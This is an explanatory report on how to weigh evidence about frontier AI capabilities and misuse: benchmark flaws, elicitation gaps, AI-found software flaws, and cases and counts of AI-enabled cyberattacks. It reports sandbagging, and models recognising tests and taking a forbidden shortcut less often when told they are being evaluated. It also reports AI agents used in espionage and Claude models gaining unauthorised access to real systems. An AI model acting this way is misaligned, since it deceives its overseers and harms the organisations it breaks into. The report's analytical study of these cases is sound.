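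Even 629 fixes is only about 12% of the flaws reported. Some delay is normal, and many of the reports were recent. On 22 May, maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to dashboard figures preserved in a post on a security mailing list run by Openwall (2026). But even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by that date, more than half of the 1,596 would have gone unfixed for five months, apart from any that Anthropic later removed as duplicates.

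People's time is the main constraint. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000. A better model would lengthen this queue unless it also helped people check candidates and write fixes. The number of flaws a model finds is therefore a poor measure of how much safer it makes software. The number of fixes is also an incomplete measure, because Anthropic does not track how many users have installed them.

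The ledger is less informative about what an attacker could do. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and argues that the danger is smaller than Anthropic suggested. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic reported the flaws to people who could fix them, and a successful reporting programme would keep exploitation low. An attacker who found the same flaws would keep them secret, but would still have to turn one into a working attack and use it against a defended system. The ledger does not test whether an attacker could do this.

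Other people are increasingly finding the same flaws, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For flaws reported from January 2027, the company will therefore wait 30 or 45 days before publishing, depending on severity, instead of 90. Rediscovery makes slow repairs more dangerous, because an attacker may find the flaw before the fix is ready. Crediting one model with a discovery also becomes harder, since another might have found the same flaw a few weeks later.

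### Designs that a laboratory must build

Biological designs take more work to test than software flaws because someone has to make them first. Computer tests are a poor substitute for physical tests. OpenAI wrote about an earlier, specialised protein model that such tests are "often of limited value", since a better score may not make a model more useful in the real world.

In December 2025, OpenAI published a study with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure for molecular cloning, which copies chosen pieces of DNA. Scientists tested each version and gave the results to the model, which then suggested further changes. The best version produced 79 times as many verified copies as the original from the same amount of DNA.

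This is direct evidence that the model's suggestions worked, but trained scientists supplied the laboratory, the manual skill and the measurements. Most beginners in the Active Site trial failed at cloning even with a model's help, so a better procedure might not have helped them much. The improvement also would not make research 79 times faster, because many projects need only one correct copy. The comparison was with a standard procedure, so it does not show how much experienced scientists would have improved that procedure with the same number of attempts.

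Designing proteins from scratch is a harder test, since most random sequences would do nothing useful. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests of proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs gave evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

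A low success rate can be enough for someone who can recognise a success, as with repeated attempts at a programming problem. If the 11% success rate held for every target and designs succeeded independently, a laboratory that tested 20 designs for one target would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that bound. Someone without a laboratory could not tell which of the 20, if any, worked.

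Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the 11% isn't due to GPT-6.2 alone. Researchers could measure its contribution by giving the same specialised models and laboratory budget to scientists working without it. Binding is only an early step towards a medicine. The protein must also change what its target does, survive in the body and avoid causing harm, none of which the binding tests examined.

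A complete virus genome is harder still to design, because its many parts have to work together. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used specialised models to design genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

Those 16 show that models of this kind can design a working bacteriophage genome. The success rate of about 5% is harder to apply elsewhere, because experts chose the most promising designs to build, and a random selection would probably have done worse. The researchers also had a well-equipped laboratory and started from a small, well-studied virus. Bacteriophages might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot, but the researchers did not test the new ones in patients. Their results are also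 very weak evidence about viruses that infect people, because those viruses have different hosts and often much larger genomes.

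## Why a test result can differ from what the model can do

If a virus built from a model's design infects bacteria in a laboratory, there is little doubt that the design works. But most conclusions about models rest on test scores, which depend on both the model and how the testers ran the test. Researchers can measure the effect of the test setup by keeping the model the same and changing one part of the test, such as its budget or its grader.

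### Elicitation gaps

Weak elicitation makes scores too low, by amounts that vary widely between tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 more tokens than testers usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tried | Average gain, in points |
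|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual budgets for the two software tests were already generous, so raising them added little. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the researchers used only 12 problems, so each was worth more than eight percentage points. HealthBench scores hardly changed even with hundreds of times more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program.

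AISI also recalculated time horizons on its narrow cyber tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. The 80% horizon of the leading models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation because, according to AISI, the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Testers who keep the same small budget to make models comparable may therefore underestimate how fast capability is growing.

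A test result can also depend on the prompt. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that standard prompts hid the ability of larger models on 7.7% of benchmark problems. Smaller models did better on these problems under standard prompts, but larger models did better when asked for brief answers.

The tools and scaffold around a model can also have a large effect on its score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores on this programming test improved significantly in February 2026, after Epoch upgraded its scaffold, task environments and token limits. Epoch then retested key models and now shows only the new results by default. Otherwise, readers might have credited newer models with gains that came from the upgrades.

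McFadyen and colleagues describe their gains as a lower bound because they used only simple, general methods. For example, they did not train the models further. A well-funded group with a model's weights could train it on the exact kind of task the group cared about, so a test without further training is weak evidence about what such a group could achieve.

### One success in a hundred attempts

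A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts will look incapable in most tests. It has an 82% chance of failing ten times in a row, but about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. These figures assume that attempts are independent. If the model always solves the same two tasks in a hundred and never solves the rest, more attempts would not help.

The 87% is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Someone who picks one of the 100 answers at random still has a 2% chance of being right. Even if a check passes every right answer and only 2% of the wrong ones, the first answer to pass will be right only about half the time.

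McFadyen and colleagues measured how much repeated submissions improve models' scores with and without feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro the gains were closer, at 16.0 and 12.7 points, perhaps because a model can often check whether its code works.

Even the gains without feedback reflect lenient scoring, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any submitted answer was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

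How much an attacker could do with an unreliable model depends partly on how quickly they can check each attempt and what it uses up. Someone looking for a software flaw can see a program crash, so a 2% success rate may be enough. Someone working on a biological procedure may wait weeks to learn that an attempt has failed, and each attempt uses up materials.

### Refusals and inexperienced users

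If testers mark refusals as wrong answers, a model with strong safeguards looks less capable than it is. This became a problem with Claude Fable 5, because an older model, Opus 4.8, answered some questions in its place. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw this happen on about 8% of the tasks in its index. It kept the older model's answers, so its published score combined the results of two models. Vals AI, another testing company, published one score that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

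Suppose the newer model would get 70% of tasks right without safeguards and the older one 50%. If the safeguards sent 8% of typical tasks to the older model, the blended score would be 68.4%. Counting those tasks as failures would give 64.4%. The choice of scoring rule could easily change a model's ranking, but both scores are lower than the 70% that someone could get by bypassing the safeguards.

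Safeguards can also lower scores on harmless work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, yet Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench in Anthropic's own results. The blogger attributes the gap to cyber safeguards interfering with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

In his essay for METR, Righetti explains that a trial with people measures the model's capability combined with the participants' ability to use it. Participants' inexperience can therefore hide part of what a model can do. This may have happened in Active Site's trial, where roughly 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, though Righetti says more data is needed to tell whether images would have helped. Other companies may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

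### Models that hold back or recognise a test

A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic reports in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that monitoring found no instances of it. That is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring would have caught sandbagging, which developers could check by training a model to underperform on purpose and seeing whether the monitoring detects it.

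Developers have much more evidence that models recognise tests. In April 2026, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's system card. Anthropic found these signs with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity rather than its written output. Anthropic adds in its system card for Mythos 5 that models do not always mention their suspicion, so counting written remarks alone would underestimate the rate.

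*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages are not comparable with the 29% because they count only transcripts in which the internal signs connect the suspicion to a concrete choice by the model. Its main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

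In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, outside researcher peralice (2026) tried to estimate how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. The researcher put models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, and in some runs added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The researcher calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and the comparison used one environment. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the sentence, the true effect of recognition is larger than these figures suggest.

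The experiment concerns propensity, and the error is worrying because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Anthropic has sometimes withheld results because of this problem. Its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), leaves out the full results of a set of extreme scenarios because the model often recognised them as tests.

Recognizing that a task is a test could also change a model's capability score, but the shortcut experiment does not show by how much. Testers can estimate the effect by running the same tasks with and without signs that they are a test. They can also train the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score then rises more than such brief training could explain, the model probably already had the ability.

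### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

Scores can also be too high, most obviously when a model has seen the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test that had both this problem and faulty grading. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, with 500 problems left after three experts reviewed each candidate. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether progress was limited by the models or by the test.

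Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most of the faulty problems had automatic tests that were too strict. In one case, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

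Faults like these make scores too low. About 82 of the 500 problems had them, so a model with no inside knowledge could hardly score much above 84%, even if it programmed perfectly. More problems may be faulty, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 that o3 usually solved.

The models already knew details of some test problems, which came from public software projects that AI developers also use as training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one mentioned a detail from the project's later release notes. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for at least some of them.

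This does not show how many points each model gained from memorization, but 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. The two faults also interact, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the function name that the strict tests require. OpenAI concluded that progress on the test increasingly reflected how much of the test was in a model's training data, and stopped reporting scores.

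OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that test as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 tasks are broken. The best model had scored 80.3%, well above the roughly 70% of tasks that are sound, so it must have passed some broken ones. Some of these had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Copying may also have contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting records of later changes and cutting off network access.

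### Graders that accept too much

Strict tests lowered some scores on SWE-bench Verified, but the automatic grader also accepted work that experts would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers turned down about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the grader. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 fixes written by people that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of those.

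Maintainers evidently also disagree with past decisions about human work, so METR adjusted the models' approval rates. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, METR counted that as 50%, because 34% is half the 68% approval rate for human work. After the adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was still about 24 points below the automatic score. Without it, the gap would have been about 35 points, and readers would have blamed the models for much ordinary disagreement among reviewers.

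METR also checked for the opposite error, in which the grader rejects a valid fix, and found it in only one of 27 problems. This need not contradict OpenAI's audit. OpenAI asked whether a test could reject a correct fix, while METR asked whether maintainers would accept particular fixes that had failed. A fix that fails an unfair test can also be wrong. With only 27 problems, METR's result is also compatible with a rate as high as 19%.

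The models had one attempt and no comments from reviewers, whereas a human programmer usually gets feedback and can revise. METR therefore doesn't treat the rejections as a limit on capability, and expects better elicitation to fix many of the problems. The automatic score overstated how useful the models' work was as submitted, but the same models may be able to produce better work after feedback than the work the maintainers judged.

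Reading transcripts can help catch grading errors, but only if the reader is careful. When peralice first skimmed the runs in which a grader had flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, the grader seemed to be wrong. On a closer reading, peralice found that the model's description of its solution did not match the numbers in its code.

### Training towards the test and tidy tasks

A developer can raise a model's score by giving it a lot of practice on questions similar to those in the test, without training it on the actual ones. Hong, Burnham and Bye compare this to preparing a high school student for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The skill the model gains is real but may be narrow. If it is, the score will overstate how well the model does related work that takes a different form.

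New questions can show whether a model has memorised answers or has only practised a narrow range of problems. GPT-6.2 Astra scored similarly on the first and second versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, but this is good evidence against memorisation only if the second version contains new problems rather than reworded answers. Recent models have also beaten experts on a separate biology test, so leaked virology questions could not explain all of their success. Private tests written by experts further reduce the risk of memorisation, but they are expensive and outsiders cannot easily check them for faults.

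The tidiness of test tasks is harder to correct for. A programming test usually comes with a clear description and a known solution, while an employee may have to work out what the problem is. The gap between test results and performance on real work can therefore be large. When Epoch AI tested the leading models on its own staff's work, they met about two-thirds of the requirements.

The table sets out how each error usually changes a score, how testers can notice it and what they can do about it.

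| Cause | Effect on the score | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little computing | Too low | Scores are still rising at the largest budget | Raise the budget until they level off |
| Poor prompts, tools or training | Too low | Another set-up does much better | Try several set-ups on separate practice tasks |
| Refusals | Too low | Logs contain refusals or another model's answers | Test without safeguards and publish both scores |
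| Inexperienced users | Too low | The model alone outperforms people who use it | Train participants and test the model alone |
| Sandbagging | Too low | The score is far below those on related tests | Train briefly on similar tasks and test again |
| Test recognition | Usually too reassuring about behaviour | Behaviour changes when the model learns it is a test | Compare runs with and without such signs |
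| Leaked questions | Too high | The model can recite questions or answers | Use new, unpublished questions |
| Training towards the test | Too high | Scores on similar new tests lag behind | Change the format and the source of tasks |
| Lenient grader | Too high | Experts reject work that passed | Have experts review a random sample of passes |
| Strict grader | Too low | Experts accept work that failed | Have experts review a random sample of failures |
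| Tidy tasks | Too high | The model does worse on real work | Use tasks from real work, with their missing details |

### Why a success proves more than a failure

A success under fair conditions proves that the model can do the task. The conditions are fair if the model had not already seen the answer, nobody helped it beyond what the stated conditions allowed, the grader was right, and a lucky guess was very unlikely. Later failures do not disprove that the model was capable of the task when it succeeded, though one success does not show that it can do the task reliably.

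Failing a test is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the testers' elicitation methods would probably have revealed it. Suppose that before the test there is a 50% chance the model has the ability. If the methods would reveal an existing ability 95% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 5%. If they would reveal it only 40% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 38%. A success on a fair test raises it to nearly 100% in both cases.

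If a model fails a written test even when testers have worked hard to draw out its best performance, that failure can be better evidence of how dangerous the model is than a pass would be, because causing harm requires more than knowledge.

The most direct way for testers to support a claim of adequate elicitation is to show that scores have stopped rising as the token budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth of less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens as a sign of levelling off. By that standard, all six models they tested on TerminalBench were still improving at the largest budget, as were all ten on AISI's capture-the-flag challenges, so those scores are lower bounds on what the models can do. Scores can also level off because a limit on the number of steps or a poor scaffold stops a model from using the extra tokens, so a flat curve is not conclusive.

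Testers can also read the failed attempts to see whether the model made a mistake, refused, or lost its connection to a tool. Including a task that the model is known to be able to do helps too, because failure there would suggest a broken set-up. The result is more convincing if an independent team with different tools gets a similar score.

Readers can judge these efforts only if developers describe them. Under the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, developers should state the exact version tested, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, and what result would have led them to conclude that a dangerous capability was present or absent. This last item is especially useful if developers publish it before testing, because they then can't move the threshold after seeing the score.

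How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat model. A small budget may be realistic for a lone beginner with little money, while a test relevant to a well-resourced team should use a large one. Evidence that a test used enough elicitation also goes out of date, because newer models make better use of large budgets. A set-up that drew out nearly everything last year's model could do may miss much of what its successor can do. Prices also fall, so an individual may be able to afford an attempt that only a wealthy organisation could afford when the model came out a year earlier.

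## Cases and counts of harm after release

A test result depends on how hard the testers tried. People who misuse a released model can spend months on it and combine it with other tools and their own skills. Records of what they achieved are the most direct evidence of harm, but nobody collects them under controlled conditions. A case report usually lacks the comparison group, fixed task and complete count of attempts that a good trial has.

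### Four questions to ask about a case

Before treating a case as evidence about a model, we need answers to four questions:

1. Did the person use a generative model?
2. What did the model contribute?
3. Did the act succeed?
4. Would it have happened without the model?

The best evidence that someone used a model comes from the developer's logs, chat histories on a suspect's devices, or malicious software that contacts a language model as it runs. The style of a program or an email is weaker evidence, because people can also write neat code comments and fluent English.

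Many reports record only that AI was used, not how much it contributed to the harm. The CBS News headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) is an example. An attack could be "linked" to AI because a chatbot corrected the spelling in the ransom note or because an AI agent broke into the victim's network.

Anyone counting harms also needs to check whether each reported attack succeeded, because reports often mix attacks with attempts and even predictions. The OECD's monitor of AI news separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which harm is only plausible. It labels press forecasts like those collected in the OECD's *AI Predicted to Drive Sophisticated Cybersecurity Threats by 2026* (2025) as hazards.

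The hardest thing to establish is whether the act would have happened anyway, because a single case has no control group. Investigators have to infer this from the person's skills, the alternatives available and the order of events. Skill has become harder to judge, because an attack that looks expert may now come from someone who isn't an expert. Analysts used to rate attackers partly by how sophisticated their methods were and how many they used, but Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, conclude from a year of Anthropic's investigations that AI undermines this way of rating them.

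### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to hacking tools and directed it at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies.

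There is little doubt that the attackers used Claude, because they worked through Anthropic's own service, which logged their activity. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

Security researchers questioned that estimate, and Ars Technica collected their objections. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same attack, so outsiders could not check its account. The hacking tools were mostly well-known open-source programs, and some researchers compared Claude's role to that of automated attack software that has existed for decades. Anthropic also corrected its announcement from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

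The missing traces are a weakness because Anthropic sells the model and may benefit if people think it is powerful. But even if the figure of 80% to 90% were accurate, it would be a poor measure of the model's contribution. An ordinary scanning program sends nearly all the network probes in an attack, but that doesn't mean it does nearly all the hacking. If people chose the targets and decided when to go further, their few decisions may have been essential.

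The attackers got into only a small number of the organisations. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work, or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. A state-backed group could probably have broken into some of the same organisations with its own staff. Claude may mainly have let a few people attack many targets at once. The case is good evidence that an agent could carry out long stretches of a real attack in 2025, but it does not show how many of the break-ins would not have happened without Claude.

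### Attacks by agents in 2026

Better evidence came a year later from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that does not sell models. It described a set of agent-driven attacks in November 2026, in an account quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026). Agents looked for weaknesses in the internet-facing systems of several organisations in quick succession and tried to exploit them. Some services went down, and some systems were compromised, which gave the attackers a foothold for further activity by agents or people.

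According to the NCSC, the agents exploited no new weaknesses and used tools that a typical attacker already had. But they let attackers work faster and more persistently at low cost, using open models or access to closed ones bought from illegal resellers.

A person could therefore have carried out any one of these break-ins, but probably not as many. Suppose a person can try 10 organisations a week, an agent can try 500, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. On average, the person would break into one organisation every ten weeks and the agent into five a week, although the agent is no better at any single attempt. A test on one simulated network would not reveal this advantage.

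A developer can establish the facts of a break-in more easily when its own model carried it out. Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. It could check its own records of what the models did, whereas the victim of an ordinary attack usually has to reconstruct events from the traces left behind.

Other accounts from the same year give much less evidence. The consultancy Booz Allen (2026) writes that suspected Chinese state actors had "reportedly" used autonomous capabilities against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. A second-hand account with unnamed victims is worth investigating, but it can't support a conclusion about what a model contributed.

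### A bombing and a fraud

After a physical attack, investigators can sometimes read what the attacker asked a chatbot. On 1 January 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas and slightly injured seven people. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, had shot himself just before the explosion. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The local sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

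The chat logs show that Livelsberger used the chatbot and what it answered, but not which answers he relied on. Investigators were unsure what had set off the explosion, so nobody knows whether the chatbot's information helped to cause it. Livelsberger also had military training and could have used a search engine, so the case is weak evidence of uplift.

Chat logs would be more informative alongside a timeline of the suspect's purchases and searches. If someone bought materials before asking about them, the model did not suggest the purchase. If the plan changed right after an answer, the model probably influenced it. Police normally examine chat histories only after a crime or a warning, so even a full timeline would leave out everyone who asked similar questions and hurt nobody. Such logs cannot show how often these questions lead to violence.

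A fraud against the engineering firm Arup gives better evidence of a model's effect than the bombing does. In January 2024, an employee in Hong Kong received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer, and suspected a scam. The employee then joined a video call with what seemed to be familiar colleagues, all of them AI-generated fakes, and afterwards paid out about US$25 million. Since the employee had doubted the message before the call, the fake video probably made the difference, although the fraudsters might have found another way to persuade the employee.

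### The AI Hacking Incidents record

A few cases can't show whether misuse is growing, so researchers also collect and count reported cases. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online record, lists 289 cyberattacks reported between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. It grades each attack by the strength of the evidence that AI was used.

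| Grade | Attacks | Evidence that the attackers used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator states it, with evidence such as logs or recovered prompts |
| Strong | 110 | A credible security firm or agency infers it from traces, such as comments in the code |
| Suspected | 33 | It is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim |

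The grades concern only whether attackers used AI. Anthropic's espionage case fits the definition of "confirmed" because the company had logs, even though researchers dispute what Claude contributed. A separate label describes how much of the attack the AI ran. AI ran 25 of the attacks on its own and 67 semi-autonomously, and assisted a person in the other 197. The 289 attacks include failed attempts, such as one in July 2024 to impersonate the head of Ferrari with a cloned voice.

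The next table shows how the record has grown. The third column combines the attacks that AI ran alone with those it ran semi-autonomously.

| Year | Reported attacks | Run at least partly by AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The number of reported AI-assisted attacks depends on how many took place, what share of them someone noticed, and what share of those someone wrote about, so the rise from 80 to 177 reports doesn't show that attacks more than doubled in 2026. Suppose the number of attacks stayed the same, while the share noticed rose from 10% to 15% and the share of those written about rose from 20% to 30%. The count would be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as high, which is close to the recorded rise. These percentages are invented, but growing interest in AI could easily produce changes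 of that size. The record comes with a similar warning that its counts include only what people noticed and wrote up.

The counts also can't be converted into rates. That would require a denominator, such as the total number of cyberattacks or of people who tried to misuse a model, and nobody knows either number.

The growing share of attacks that AI ran itself is harder to explain by changes in reporting alone, because models also became much better at attacking simulated networks on their own over the same period. At least part of the rise is probably real. Journalists and security firms may still prefer to write about autonomous attacks, which would inflate the 45%.

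Most entries depend on a single source. Of the 289 attacks, 201 have one publisher, 57 have two or more independent publishers, and 31 are known only through an incident database. Reports name the model in 119 cases. Developers can see misuse of their own services, but they have no logs from someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The record may therefore miss many attacks that use open-weight models, which matters because the NCSC found attackers using cheap open models.

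### Polls that found no rise and an estimate that nearly tripled

If AI had made cybercrime far more common, many people should have noticed. In June and September 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked US adults about cyber incidents. Edelman reports for Epoch that the polls showed no detectable increase in the share who had experienced one since Claude Fable 5 launched in June.

A poll avoids much of the reporting bias in official records because it reaches people who never told the authorities. Only 28% of scam victims reported the scam to local or state authorities, and 15% reported it to federal law enforcement, according to AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026). If the 28% rose to 42%, reports to local and state authorities would increase by half even if the number of scams stayed the same.

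Another estimate seems to contradict the polls. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* (2026) repeats a social media post's claim that annualised cyber incidents rose from 3,500 to almost 10,000 after the launches of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The post attributes the estimate to "Rand Group", which probably means RAND, although a software consultancy also uses that name. The post does not define an incident or explain the method, so the estimate deserves little weight until readers can check it against the original.

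An "annualised" count is the count for a shorter period scaled up to a year. If that period was a month, incidents rose from about 290 to about 830, and one unusually bad month could explain the rise. The timing is also weak evidence that the two models caused the rise, since many other things changed in the same six months.

The estimate of almost 10,000 cannot cover all cyber incidents, so it must use a narrower definition or a limited set of sources. Verizon's annual study of data breaches for 2026 analysed more than 31,000 incidents, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). In the UK, organisations reported 1,371 cyber incidents to the data protection regulator between July and September 2026, according to Martin's *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator* (2026). That is a pace of about 5,500 a year in one country.

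The extra 6,500 incidents a year are most likely attacks on organisations, while the polls count people, so both results could be right. If each incident affected 100 different US adults who noticed, that would be 650,000 people, or about a quarter of 1% of adults, which is too few for an ordinary poll to detect.

Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a related survey, questioned 2,015 adults. Two polls of about that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to about 12.8% in the share of people reporting an incident. They could easily miss a smaller rise, even though 2.8% of US adults is more than seven million people. But the polls would almost certainly have detected a tripling of the share.

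The period a poll covers also matters. If people were asked in both June and September about the past 12 months, the two periods would overlap by nine months. Even if incidents had doubled since June, the yearly figure would rise by only about a quarter, from 10% to 12.5%. A question about the past month would show a sudden change much more clearly.

Surveys also differ in what they count as an incident. In Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report*, about nine in ten Americans had encountered a cyberattack or an attempted scam, but only 17% had lost money to a scam. In a Pew Research Center survey (2025), 10% said ransomware had blocked their computer until they paid. Attempts might increase without more people losing money, for instance if banks stopped more of the payments.

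Counts of attacks on organisations also conflict. The figures in the table come from *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026).

| What someone counted | Period in 2026 | Result | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct data breaches in the US | January to June | 1,969 | About 10% fewer |
| Organisations named on criminals' leak sites | January to September | 7,561 | About 40% more |
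| Attempted attacks per organisation per week | October | 2,550 | 32% more |

None of these is a complete count of successful attacks. Only 21 US states publish the breach reports they receive. Leak sites mostly list victims that refused to pay, so the number listed could rise because fewer victims pay. Many of the attempted attacks were automated scans for weaknesses. The breach figures end in June, too early to show much effect from models released in April or later.

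Stevenson also describes how differently sources can count a single attack. In April 2026, criminals broke into Canvas, an education platform that serves more than 8,000 institutions. The attackers claimed to have data on 275 million people, while public filings confirmed about 18,400. Official records listed the break-in as 15 filings. The same attack can therefore add from one to 275 million to a total, depending on the source.

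Companies that help victims recover from cyberattacks also report different changes. In EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026), Sygnia says it recorded three times as many attacks in October as a year earlier, while other companies' counts stayed near last year's level. A company's count depends partly on how many clients it has, so we can't treat one company's tripling as a trend.

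These figures suggest that ransomware attacks on organisations probably increased in 2026, while harm that ordinary Americans noticed did not increase dramatically. They don't show how much AI affected either one.

### Recorded software flaws

The clearest change in 2026 was a rise in the number of known software flaws, which are listed in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. The monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to 106,057 flaws for January to November 2026, compared with 42,369 for the same months of 2025. By September, the total had passed a June forecast of about 66,000 for the whole year, reported in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

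The surge includes serious flaws, not just trivial bugs. In November 2026, 46% of newly recorded flaws were rated high or critical, compared with 41% a year earlier. Epoch AI (2026) found that the June count of such flaws across 21 major software companies and projects was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch thinks AI almost certainly made flaws easier to find, but more people may also have been looking.

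The way organisations report flaws can also change the totals. The Linux project gained the right to assign CVE numbers in February 2024 and began giving them to thousands of bug fixes, which raised the count without making Linux less secure. A fall in the count can also mislead, because it often means staff were ill or on holiday, according to Help Net Security.

A count of recorded software flaws measures how many were discovered, not how much harm they caused. The Next Web reports that software companies found many of the flaws in their own products, which gave them a chance to fix the flaws before attackers found them.

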